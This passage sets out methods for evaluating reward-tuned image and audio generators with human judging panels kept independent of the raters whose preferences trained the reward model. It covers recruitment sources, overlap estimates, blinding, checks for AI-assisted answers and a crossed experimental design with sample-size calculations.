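The developer first defines the target population specifically enough to recruit from it, for example "adults in Brazil who use the app at least once a month" rather than "users". Writing the definition down in advance also keeps the developer from running several panels and then deciding that the most favourable one represents the target population.

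### Document the training raters

The next step is to list everyone whose judgements may have influenced the generator. A downloaded reward model can have several sources of judgements, as HPSv3 does, and each source needs its own entry. The entry should state who recruited the raters, where and when, how many took part, how much each person rated, what test they had to pass and what guideline they followed.

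Some raters influence the training data only indirectly. Ma and colleagues, for example, used an aesthetic predictor to score the photographs they collected for HPD v3. Aesthetic predictors usually learn from people's ratings, so those people belong on the list too.

Developers who collect their own preference data should keep a private record of the raters' account IDs. Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) warn in *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science* that worker IDs on Mechanical Turk aren't anonymous, and advise researchers not to publish them with their data.

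If the training raters are unknown, the dataset's creators or the vendor may answer an email asking where they were recruited, and the paper may give clues such as a currency, a language or a date. Otherwise, it's safest to assume that any large crowd platform could have supplied some of them. Two panels from unrelated sources are then more useful than one panel twice the size. If both prefer the tuned generator by a similar margin, a hidden link between one panel and the training raters is a less likely explanation, although a shared bias is still possible. The published result should describe the overlap as unknown rather than claim there was none.

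### Choose a different source

A new study on the same platform can recruit many of the same people. In *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) estimated that a typical laboratory could reach only about 7,300 workers in any three months, although Amazon advertised more than 500,000 registered workers. They combined records from seven laboratories, covering 114,460 completed sessions by 33,408 people between 2012 and 2015. Of those people, 36% had worked for more than one of the laboratories. About half of the workers in the pool were replaced every seven months.

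Repeat encounters are more likely when a few very active workers complete many of the tasks. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* cites estimates that the busiest 1% of workers completed 11% of research tasks and the busiest 10% completed 41%. According to the 2017 review by Stewart and colleagues, the median worker reported taking part in about 160 academic studies in the previous month. Experience varies by platform. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Mechanical Turk participants reported taking more surveys in the past year than Prolific participants did.

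Mechanical Turk is no longer an option for new panels. PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026) reports that Amazon decided to close it on September 30, 2026, and that many workers had already moved to competing platforms. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes relying on it as a full-time job, and people in that position will probably look for similar work elsewhere. Someone who labelled training data on Mechanical Turk in 2024 could therefore join a Prolific panel in 2027, and no account ID would show that it was the same person.

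There is little direct evidence on how many people work on several platforms. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Toloka about their past experiences with longitudinal studies, which call the same people back over time. Around 90% of the experiences that Mechanical Turk and Prolific workers reported were on their own platform. About 9% of Mechanical Turk workers' experiences were on Prolific, and 6% of Prolific workers' experiences were on Mechanical Turk. Toloka workers reported more experiences on other platforms, with 17% on Mechanical Turk and 19% on Prolific. These figures don't show how many people have accounts on two platforms, because many have never joined a longitudinal study.

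Recruiting from a different platform may not change how raters score technical faults. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) repeated its tests five times on Mechanical Turk and five times on Prolific, with new participants each time. The average scores for individual clips had a correlation of 0.94 between the two platforms, though Prolific participants penalised frozen frames more heavily. These tests covered damaged video, so raters from the two platforms might still disagree about style.

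Mobile apps and survey companies are alternatives to crowd platforms for recruiting a panel, but they can be more expensive. Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis (2025), in *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, ran the same study on several services in 2021. A response cost $1.21 on Prolific, $1.45 on Mechanical Turk, $3.00 on Pollfish, which recruits people inside mobile apps, and $3.88 through the survey company Qualtrics. About 3% of participants dropped out on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, compared with more than half on Pollfish and Qualtrics. When that many people drop out, those who remain may be unusually patient. About 72% of Pollfish participants used a mobile device, compared with 21% on Prolific, and a small screen can hide faults that are obvious on a large one.

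To recruit a probability-sampled panel, the organiser draws names or addresses at random from a list that covers the population and invites those people, so nobody can join by signing up. Some people decline, which leaves gaps, but the panel is not made up of people who look for online tasks.

| Source | Cost | Independence from the training raters | Fit to the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
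| App users | low per vote if the app already exists | poor if the app's votes trained the reward model, otherwise good | best for claims about that app |
| Crowd platform | about $1–4 per response in the 2021 comparison, more for long tasks | good only if the training raters came from elsewhere | moderate for the general public |
| Probability-sampled panel | usually high | good unless the training raters came from the same panel | best for claims about a whole country |
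| Experts | high per person | poor if similar experts screened the training raters, as for HPD v3 | good for professional tools, weak for the public |

An expensive probability sample isn't always necessary. The 2017 review by Stewart and colleagues describes a comparison in political science in which 32 of 39 results from a high-quality probability sample also appeared in a Mechanical Turk sample. Those experiments measured how people responded to different treatments, not which pictures they liked, but they suggest that a crowd panel from an unrelated platform is a reasonable default and that random sampling is most worthwhile when a developer makes a claim about the public.

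### Find out where the votes go

The same vendor may supply raters for both training and evaluation. One example is Rapidata, which collects votes through mobile apps. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) used Rapidata's raters to compare four image generators, collecting more than 2 million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries. The paper also suggests that developers could use Rapidata's raters for feedback during training.

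Researchers have since trained on such votes. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a reward model whose image-generation data came from HPD v3 and a Rapidata dataset. Yang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 700,000 images with Rapidata preference labels. The images came from generators such as Flux and DALL-E 3. Both were in the 2024 comparison, which collected just over 700,000 votes on each of its three questions. Yang and colleagues may therefore have trained on votes that Rapidata first collected for evaluation.

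Rapidata also supplies evaluation panels. In *Correction Training for Diffusion Models*, Ahn, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to correct an image generator's predictions and had Rapidata's raters compare the results with the original generator's. Across 80 prompts with ten votes each, the raters preferred the corrected images for quality 60.75% of the time. The correction network learned from existing images, not from a reward model, so this step introduced no training raters who could also be on the panel. If the researchers had instead tuned their generator on the reward model in *RationalRewards*, the panel would have come from a pool that supplied some of that reward model's training data.

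Having some of the same people rate both the training data and the evaluation would hardly matter in a pool this large, since each person in the 2024 comparison gave about 15 votes on average. Shared viewing conditions could matter more. Raters took 12.5 seconds on average to complete a session of up to three preference choices. People who glance at pictures in a mobile app may favour whatever stands out, and a reward model trained on their votes would learn that preference. Other Rapidata raters would then favour images that match it. Nobody has tested this, but a developer could cheaply do so by showing the same images to people on larger screens with no time pressure.

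Before hiring a vendor, a developer should ask whether the vendor sold votes to any project on the list of training sources, and whether it recruits through other companies. A vendor can exclude people who worked on a particular dataset, but the rest of its pool was still recruited through the same channels.

Public voting sites carry a similar risk. Ban and colleagues tuned a generator on votes from Arena and then reported its rank on Arena. Ma and colleagues used Midjourney users' choices on Discord as preference labels. Someone who picks a favourite picture on such a site may not know that the choice will train a reward model. Developers can check a site's terms and published datasets before relying on its leaderboard. Counting only votes cast after the training data's cutoff date excludes votes the reward model learned from, but many of the voters may be the same.

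### Estimate how many people the groups share

When a developer can't match identities, a method from ecology gives a rough estimate of the overlap. To count the fish in a murky pond, a biologist catches some, tags them and returns them. If the tagged catch was five fish, and one in four of the next day's catch has a tag, the pond holds about 20 fish. This is capture-recapture. For two samples of people from one pool,

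pool size ≈ (people in sample 1 × people in sample 2) / people in both

Stewart and colleagues give the example of two surveys that ran on Mechanical Turk at the same time in 2015, from separate accounts. One reached 9,950 workers and the other 3,014, and 1,839 people took both. The formula gives 9,950 × 3,014 / 1,839, or about 16,300 workers. That is more than the 7,300 for a typical laboratory, partly because large studies reach more of the pool.

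A developer can run two small pilot tasks on a platform, count the people who appear in both, and estimate the pool's size, N. That number also predicts how many training raters will turn up in a later panel, even if their identities are secret:

expected number shared = (training raters × share still active × panel size) / N

Suppose a dataset's creators hired 2,000 raters on a platform a year ago, and the developer now wants to recruit a panel of 200 from the same platform. On Mechanical Turk, 74% of workers remained from one quarter to the next. At that rate, about 30% of the training raters would remain after a year. If the pool of reachable workers is 7,300, the panel would include about 16 of them. If the pool is 11,800, the average number that all seven laboratories could reach together, it would include about ten.

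If the panel comes from another platform and 6% of its members also work on the first one, the same calculation with N at 7,300 gives an expected overlap of one person instead of 16. The true number could be higher, because people who work on two platforms are probably more active than most.

Differences in activity also lower the estimate of N, because busy workers are more likely to turn up in both pilots. For example, in a pool of 10,000, the busiest 1% might do 11% of the tasks and the busiest 10%, 41%. If workers within each group are equally active, two small samples will share about as many people as if they came from a pool of 3,900 equally active workers. That figure is far below the actual number of people, but it is the right one for predicting overlap if the same people were busy when the training data were collected. The pilots should therefore resemble the training task, since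 people who enjoy comparing pictures may avoid long questionnaires.

If 2,000 people had contributed about equally to the reward model's training data, having 16 of them on a panel of 200 would barely change a win rate. Any taste common to the platform's workers would still affect the other 184 judges. The overlap estimate is more useful for testing a claim that no rater took part in both stages, or for deciding whether a small team's raters are likely to reappear.

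### Exclude earlier raters and recruit widely

If the training raters' IDs are available and the panel comes from the same platform, the developer can block those accounts. Asking people whether they have done similar work is a poor substitute, and Stewart and colleagues, in their 2017 review, consider it unlikely to work. A developer who has to rely on such questions can first test them on people known to have taken part in an earlier task. If only half of them remember it, a panel in which 4% report similar work probably contains about 8% who have done it.

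How a developer posts the task also affects who sees it. Stewart and colleagues estimated that the smallest batches of tasks drew on a pool of about 3,400 workers and the largest on about 11,400. Small batches fill up quickly, so the people who watch for new work take most of the places. Higher pay didn't widen the pool, which was an estimated 8,400 workers for the lowest-paid quarter of tasks and 6,200 for the highest-paid. There are ethical reasons to pay well, but a developer who wants new raters should post one large batch and spread the places across different times of day.

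### Set quotas without screening for taste

Quotas set how many judges come from each group, such as women over 45. They should match the makeup of the target population, even if that makes the panel resemble the training raters. If most of an app's users are under 30, a panel of pensioners would be independent of young training raters but a poor guide to what users want.

Crowdworkers can differ from the public in ways that demographic quotas, such as those for age and gender, may miss. *The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents* (Rinderknecht, Doan and Sayer, 2025) compared time diaries from 136 Mechanical Turk and 156 Prolific participants with 468 from the American Time Use Survey, a national survey based on random sampling. The online participants did less housework, among other differences, though housework has no obvious connection with taste in pictures.

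Some people also claim a false identity to qualify for paid studies. *Character Misrepresentation by Amazon Turk Workers* describes this problem and proposes a standing panel that keeps collecting information about its members and removes those who misrepresent themselves. A simpler precaution is to ask for age, country and occupation before revealing which answers qualify.

An entry test can cancel the benefit of recruiting from a new pool. Suppose a developer gave HPD v3's test of agreement with artists to a new pool, half of whom would agree with the artists on 80% of pairs and half on 60%. About 93% of the people who passed would come from the 80% group, so the panel would have almost uniform tastes.

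Attention checks should therefore have answers that don't depend on taste. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen mixed in questions with an obvious correct choice. A developer could ask which of two pictures contains a dog. If people who fail such a check are allowed to finish anyway, the developer can calculate the win rate with and without them.

### Write new instructions, use new prompts and hide the systems

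A panel can pick up the training raters' trade-off between looks and accuracy from a guideline, so it needs instructions written for the target population's purpose. Ahn and colleagues asked judges one question about visual quality and another about which group of images was more diverse, telling them to ignore quality in the second. With separate questions, judges don't have to decide how much each aspect counts.

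The prompts should also be new. If a prompt appeared in the preference data, the reward model may have learned what its raters liked for that request, and the tuned generator may do unusually well on it. Members of the target population can write new prompts, or the developer can draw them at random from recent requests. The developer should fix the list of prompts before generating anything and use the first image from each system, because picking the best examples by hand would let the picker's preferences affect the results.

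Judges shouldn't know which system made which output or what the developer hopes to find. The organisers should remove watermarks and file names, match image sizes or loudness, and randomise which output appears on the left or plays first. The person who analyses the votes should also work with coded system names until the exclusions are final.

Results can vary between sets of votes on the same images. Ahn and colleagues happened to collect two sets of 800 votes on identical images in four of their settings. The share preferring the corrected images for quality differed by 2 to 4 points between the two sets, and the share preferring them for diversity differed by up to 7.5 points. A developer who compares an old panel with a new one should expect gaps of this size even if the panels have the same taste.

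### Guard against answers from AI

A person who lets a chatbot answer is no longer an independent judge. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, using only participants with approval rates above 98%. They looked for signs, such as pasted text, that a language model had helped with at least one written answer. They flagged fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk.

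Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers came from AI, and the survey asked for written opinions. Choosing between two pictures takes one click, so people have less reason to seek help, but it also leaves no pasted text, the sign that gave away many survey answers. An AI agent that controls a web browser could do the whole task. When the researchers tried such agents, the agents often disclosed that they were AI and declined surveys meant for people, but a developer can't count on every agent to do so.

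If some judges use AI to vote, the effect on the results depends on which outputs the AI prefers. Suppose the human votes were evenly split and a fifth of all votes came from a model that chose the tuned image 80% of the time. The tuned image's win rate would rise from 50% to 56%. A model could plausibly have such a preference if similar models helped to build the reward. For *RationalRewards*, a large vision-language model wrote the explanations that the reward model learned from, so judges who consulted a related model could bring its preferences back into the evaluation.

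Asking participants not to use AI may help. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in the version that included this request, although with 50 people in each version this could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. For an image or audio panel, a developer could ask for a one-sentence reason after a few of the choices, record whether people type or paste it, and remove suspicious accounts before looking at which system those accounts preferred.

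### Check the listening conditions

Audio ratings need further checks because a listener using laptop speakers in a noisy room may miss the difference between two clips. ITU-T P.808, a recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union, explains how to run speech-quality tests with crowdworkers. Listeners go through a qualification stage and practise on sample clips before rating. Trap questions, such as a clip in which a voice asks for a particular score, catch people who aren't listening.

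In one common headphone check, listeners hear three tones and pick the quietest. One tone has opposite phase in the left and right channels, so over loudspeakers the channels partly cancel in the air and that tone seems quietest. Over headphones they can't cancel, and listeners pick the tone that really is quietest. To check hearing, a developer can ask people to type numbers spoken over background noise. But if the product serves older people, excluding everyone with some hearing loss would remove part of the target population, so it's better to keep those listeners and report their results separately.

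Developers should recruit more people than they need. *An Analysis of Music Perception Skills on Crowdsourcing Platforms* recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers and discarded 16 submissions, nine for failed attention checks and seven for invalid answers.

Passing these checks doesn't make a panel independent. The listeners whose ratings trained UTMOS could pass them all, and they used a scale similar to P.808's standard five-point quality scale. If a speech generator's reward came from such ratings, asking the panel to transcribe the words as well gives a result that depends less on the quality question those listeners answered.

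### Report the panel

The 2017 review by Stewart and colleagues includes a checklist for online studies that covers entry requirements, pay, duration, dates, repeat participation, dropouts and demographics. An evaluation of a reward-tuned generator also has to describe the training raters. The entries in this template are for an imaginary app:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | adults in Brazil who use the app at least once a month |
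| Training raters | 2,000 Prolific workers in the UK, March 2026; guideline in the appendix |
| Evaluation panel | 200 app users, November 2026; quotas for age and gender |
| Overlap of people | unknown; 3 of 200 recalled similar work on Prolific |
| Overlap of pool, demographics and instructions | different pool; both groups mostly under 40; new instructions |
| Losses | 240 started, 18 dropped out and 22 failed attention checks |
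| Pay and time | equivalent of $4 for 15 minutes |
| Prompts and outputs | 100 new prompts from app users; first output from each system |
| Blinding | no system names; random left-right order |
| Question and ties | exact wording; each tie counts as half a win |
| AI use | instruction not to use AI; 4 suspicious accounts; results with and without them |
| Result | win rate with margin of error, number of votes and results for each quota group |

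## An experiment that would measure the effect of overlap

To measure how much overlap adds to a win rate, researchers have to show the same outputs to panels with and without it.

Researchers working on text saw the risk of overlap early. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned a language model on choices by workers from the labelling company Scale AI, and called it "perilous" to judge the result with the same workers. Those workers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts, and the researchers suspected that the workers used copying as a quick check of accuracy. No separate group of raters judged the summaries, so nobody knows whether other readers would have liked them as much.

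No known study has made the full comparison for image or audio generators. Two text studies each did part of it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people on Prolific rate a chatbot's answers, then tuned seven language models separately on different groups' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings gave slightly less toxic answers than those tuned on men's. But another language model scored the answers, so the study can't show whether women preferred the models tuned on women's ratings. Each participant also rated only five of the 1,761 answers, so the groups didn't always judge the same ones.

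*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 530 human judges who had rated chatbots' answers two years earlier. They talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on the pooled choices of the original participants, and another was also adapted to each individual. Both beat the untuned model, but the individual adaptation added little. All the judges had taken part in the original data collection, so the study cannot compare them with outsiders.

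### The crossed design

The full experiment has four steps:

1. Recruit two pools, A and B, with no members in common. People in both label the same pairs of images or clips under the same instructions.
2. Train one reward model on each pool's choices, starting from the same pretrained model and using the same number of labels.
3. Tune the same generator on each reward model, several times with different random seeds.
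4. Have new people from A, B and a third pool, C, compare every tuned generator's outputs with the untuned generator's.

Using the same pairs ensures that only the raters differ. The tuning must also be equally strong for both pools. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL penalty sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the original model, so in some experiments they adjusted the penalty during training to reach a set distance, which would also work here.

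Suppose the tuned generators get these win rates against the untuned one:

| | Judges from A | Judges from B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator tuned on A | 70% | 62% |
| Generator tuned on B | 61% | 69% |

The same-pool advantage is the average win rate when judges and training raters come from the same pool, minus the average when they don't:

(70 + 69)/2 − (62 + 61)/2 = 8 points

The comparison needs both rows and both columns. With only the first row, A's judges might give higher win rates because they like tuned images more in general, whoever supplied the training data. The first column alone has a different problem, since the generator tuned on A might get a higher win rate because it is better. The full calculation cancels these differences between judges and between generators because each pool of judges and each generator appears once on each side of the minus sign.

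Each panel also favours the generator tuned on its own pool. Pool C can act as a neutral judge. If its members preferred the two tuned generators 63% and 62% of the time, an outsider would have little reason to choose one over the other.

### How many judgements it takes

A win rate p based on n independent judgements has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The same-pool advantage is half the sum of two win rates minus half the sum of the other two, so its variance is a quarter of the total for all four:

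variance = (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.61 × 0.39 + 0.69 × 0.31)/4n ≈ 0.224/n

For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With an effect of 0.08, this gives

n = 2.80² × 0.224/0.08² ≈ 275

That is 275 judgements for each of the four cells, or 1,100 in all. But judgements by one person aren't independent. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than judgements by different people) to 1 (identical). If each rater gives 20 judgements and the correlation is 0.05, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 540 judgements from 27 raters in each cell. The increase should be smaller if every rater judges both generators, because a rater's general liking for tuned images then cancels out.

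Many evaluations are too small to detect such an effect. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) collected 140 votes on overall preference for each pair of story-writing models. It calculates that a difference between two such comparisons would have to be about 18 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. In the crossed design, 140 judgements per cell could detect only an advantage of about 11 points or more, even if all the judgements were independent.

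Comparing the two tuned generators directly would take fewer judgements. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the win rates in the example imply that A's judges would choose the output from A's generator about 60% of the time, and B's judges would choose it about 42% of the time. Detecting that gap takes about 125 independent judgements per pool. But this comparison wouldn't measure how much a same-pool panel inflates the win rate over the untuned generator, which is the figure developers usually publish.

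The way prompts are divided among raters also affects how many ratings the experiment needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between models by resampling real ratings of text. In one dataset, everyone in a group had rated the same batch of 20 comments. Accounting for those batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result by a factor of two to five. It is therefore safer to give each rater a random selection of prompts than to assign a fixed batch to each small group. The organisers also need to store an anonymous rater ID with every vote, since many public datasets omit these IDs.

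### Why prompts have to vary

A rater pool's taste may affect its judgments only for certain subjects. If pool A likes dramatic lighting, its advantage could be large for landscapes and absent for product photos. A study with ten prompts might happen to include eight landscapes, and adding judges wouldn't correct the imbalance.

The wording of a prompt can affect a preference model's scores. Mannering and colleagues scored faces first with the caption "a photo of a face", then with detailed captions written by a language model. ImageReward's preference for attractive faces disappeared with the detailed captions, but the other human preference models still favored attractive faces.

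Suppose the true same-pool advantage varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten prompts, this variation alone adds a standard error of 6.3 points to the average, nearly as large as the effect. With 100 prompts it adds 2 points, and with 540 less than 1. So one judgement on each of 540 prompts gives a more precise estimate than 54 judgements on each of ten. All the panels should see the same prompts and outputs, so that differences in the material can't cause a difference between panels.

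For speech, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) found that rankings of systems in Indian languages became stable with about 100–200 raters and 500–1,000 sentences. Differences between systems with similar scores were still uncertain at that sample size.

### Why training runs have to vary

Training the reward model and tuning the generator both involve randomness. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models for text that differed only in their random seeds. These reward models were similarly accurate on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar outputs, and each tuned model closely fit the reward model used to tune it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models trained on the same data gave substantially different scores to the same answers.

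If researchers train only one reward model and one generator per pool, a difference caused by random seeds can be mistaken for a difference in taste. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three training runs with the same objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the variation between runs exceeded the difference between the two objectives. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off one chart because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of uncertainty.

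Some evidence suggests that image tuning is steadier. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with three seeds, and the final scores averaged 23.56 with a standard deviation of 0.015. But generators can reach the same score with different-looking images, and no panel compared images from the three runs. Each run took about 72 GPU-hours, so three runs for each of two pools would take about 430 GPU-hours.

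A generator that is unusually good or bad affects both panels' win rates, so most of that variation cancels. What remains is variation in the advantage itself, since one run may happen to exploit the pool's taste more than another. Nobody has measured this. If its standard deviation were 5 points, the requirements would be:

| Runs per pool | Judgements needed per cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | no number is enough |
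| 3 | about 1,100 |
| 5 | about 770 |

With one run per pool, the seeds alone contribute a standard error of 3.5 points. That is too large to detect an effect of 8 points, which requires a total standard error below 2.9. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05. It also assumes that the variation between runs is known, so a real study would need somewhat more than the table shows.

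Sampling new images from a trained generator is no substitute for training it again. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) regenerated all its images with two further sampling seeds, and each generator's average win rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points across the three rounds. This shows that the choice of images had little effect on the win rates, but not how much a second training run would have changed them.

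*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) judged differences between training recipes against the variation among repeated runs of one recipe, which was about twice what the usual error bar implied. The crossed design can include a similar control. The researchers split pool A at random into two halves and put each half through the whole procedure as if it were a separate pool. Any "advantage" between the halves is noise from the procedure, apart from the effect of individual tastes, which should be tiny in a large pool.

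### The statistical model

A mixed model estimates the same-pool advantage while allowing for differences between raters, prompts and training runs. *PLURAL* (2026) used one with participant and question effects to analyse blind votes from India, Brazil and Japan. For the crossed design, the log-odds that a judge prefers the tuned output are

β₀ + β₁G + β₂J + β₃S + u + v + w + S(u′ + v′ + w′)

- G is ½ for the generator tuned on A and −½ for the one tuned on B.
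- J is ½ for judges from A and −½ for judges from B. If pool C is included, each pool has its own term instead.
- S is 1 if the judge comes from the generator's training pool, and 0 otherwise.
- u, v and w are random effects for the rater, the prompt and the training run. They let some raters, prompts and runs produce more wins than others.
- u′, v′ and w′ let the same-pool advantage itself vary between raters, prompts and runs.

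The coefficient β₃ measures the effect of overlap. In the example it is 0.36, so sharing a pool multiplies the odds of a win by about 1.4. Leaving out the last group of terms would make β₃ look more certain than it is, because the model would then not allow the advantage to vary between prompts or between runs.

Small studies can't estimate all these terms. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, six of 18 simpler models estimated the variation between story pairs as exactly zero, which usually means there was too little data to measure it. Six training runs are also very few for estimating a variance, so the researchers should publish the advantage for each run alongside the model's result.

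### Separating the levels of overlap

The basic design measures everything that comes with a shared pool, including any similarity in age or country. More panels can separate the levels. For a generator tuned on pool A, each panel below changes one thing from the panel above it:

| Panel | Instructions | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| the training raters from A | original | – |
| new people from A | original | reusing the same people |
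| new people from A | new | sharing instructions |
| people from B with A's mix of ages, genders and countries | new | sharing a pool |
| people from B with a different mix | new | sharing demographics |

The first comparison can be biased if the training raters who return are unusually keen. Kirk and colleagues got back about a third of their original 1,500 participants after two years. To avoid this bias, researchers can have twice as many people as necessary label the data, train only on the choices of a random half, and then invite everyone back. Both halves will have had the same experience and the same chance to drop out, so the only systematic difference is whether their choices went into the reward model.

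The order of the steps can affect the results, because new instructions might change the verdict a lot in pool A and hardly at all in pool B. This difference couldn't be detected with a single sequence. Testing both sets of instructions in both pools would show it, but would require more panels.

### What each view predicts

| View | Same-pool advantage | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Use separate raters | clearly above zero | pool C agrees more with the outside judges than with the same-pool judges |
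| Use the population served | above zero if users have distinctive tastes | a panel of users best predicts what users later do, such as which images they keep |
| New raters bring the same biases | near zero | all three panels report large gains, but a task with a checkable answer shows a smaller gain or none |

An 8-point advantage would count against the idea that changing the pool makes no difference, but it wouldn't settle the dispute between the first two views. Whether 70% or 62% is the better estimate would still depend on whether pool A consists of the generator's users. Data on users' behaviour would help because it doesn't come from any panel.

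Each view could also be partly right. A study might find that sharing a rater pool gives an advantage of 3 points, and that results drop by 15 points when judges count malformed hands instead of choosing a favourite. The developer should then pay for better questions before paying for a second pool.

### What a null result would mean

With the minimum sample, the estimate has a margin of error of about 5.6 points. If the estimated advantage were 1 point, a true advantage of 8 points would be unlikely, but one of 5 points would still be quite possible. Detecting an advantage of 4 points takes four times as many judgements as the minimum sample, or about 2,150 per cell with the same clustering.

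Even a precise null result has several possible explanations, which the researchers can check in order:

- The pools may have the same taste. If at least two people from each pool label every pair, agreement within pools can be compared with agreement between them before any training starts.
- The reward models may not have learned the difference. In that case, each would predict both pools' new choices equally well.
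- The tuning may have been too light. The small model implies that the advantage grows with tuning strength, so a second, stronger setting is worth including.

A null result is good evidence that these judges don't favor the taste the reward models learned, provided that the pools differ, the reward models have learned the difference, and the tuning was strong. The result applies only to those pools and that generator, and a bias common to both pools could still inflate every win rate in the table.

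### Cheaper versions

A useful first test needs no new raters and little compute, since Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight A100 chips. Researchers could split Pick-a-Pic's 4,375 users into two random halves, set aside a fifth of the prompts, and train one copy of PickScore on each half's choices for the remaining prompts. Each copy would then predict both halves' choices for the set-aside prompts. Detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes roughly 16,500 independent choices from each half, and about 58,000 would be available. A similar split by labeller lowered the accuracy of Ouyang and colleagues' text reward models by 2.8 points.

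This test measures only the effect of reusing the same people, because both halves come from one pool. It may overstate that effect, since users tend to return to favourite subjects and a model could do better on familiar users by knowing those subjects. To imitate two pools, the researchers could instead group users by taste, using personal weights like those Bai and colleagues estimated. Groups chosen to disagree would give something close to an upper limit on the effect of pool differences. If these groups still produced similar reward models, differences between ordinary pools would be unlikely to matter much.

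The crossed design also works with best-of-n sampling instead of tuning. Both pools then judge the images that each reward model picks. This takes little computing time and removes the variation between tuning runs, but the reward models themselves still vary. In *Helping or Herding?*, two reward models trained on the same data from different pretraining seeds chose different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time. Each pool therefore needs several reward models.

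A third option is to have a second panel judge published outputs. Detecting a difference between 70% and 62% takes about 550 independent judgements from each of two panels, one from the training pool and one from outside. The version of FLUX.2-dev tuned on Arena votes would be a good candidate if its developers released the images, since Arena's visitors have already judged it. But with only one tuned generator, a gap between the panels could mean that outsiders are less impressed by tuned images in general. Adding a generator tuned on a reward that used no human ratings would help check this.

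A simpler audio task could serve as a pilot. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) used about 90,000 responses from people who accepted or rejected loudspeaker settings for requests such as "make it warmer". They mapped which settings people were most likely to accept and tuned a small language model to choose them, without a reward model. A pilot could make a separate map from each of two rater pools, then have new listeners from both pools judge the results. Equaliser settings leave far less room for taste than generated music does, so a null result would be weak evidence about music generators.
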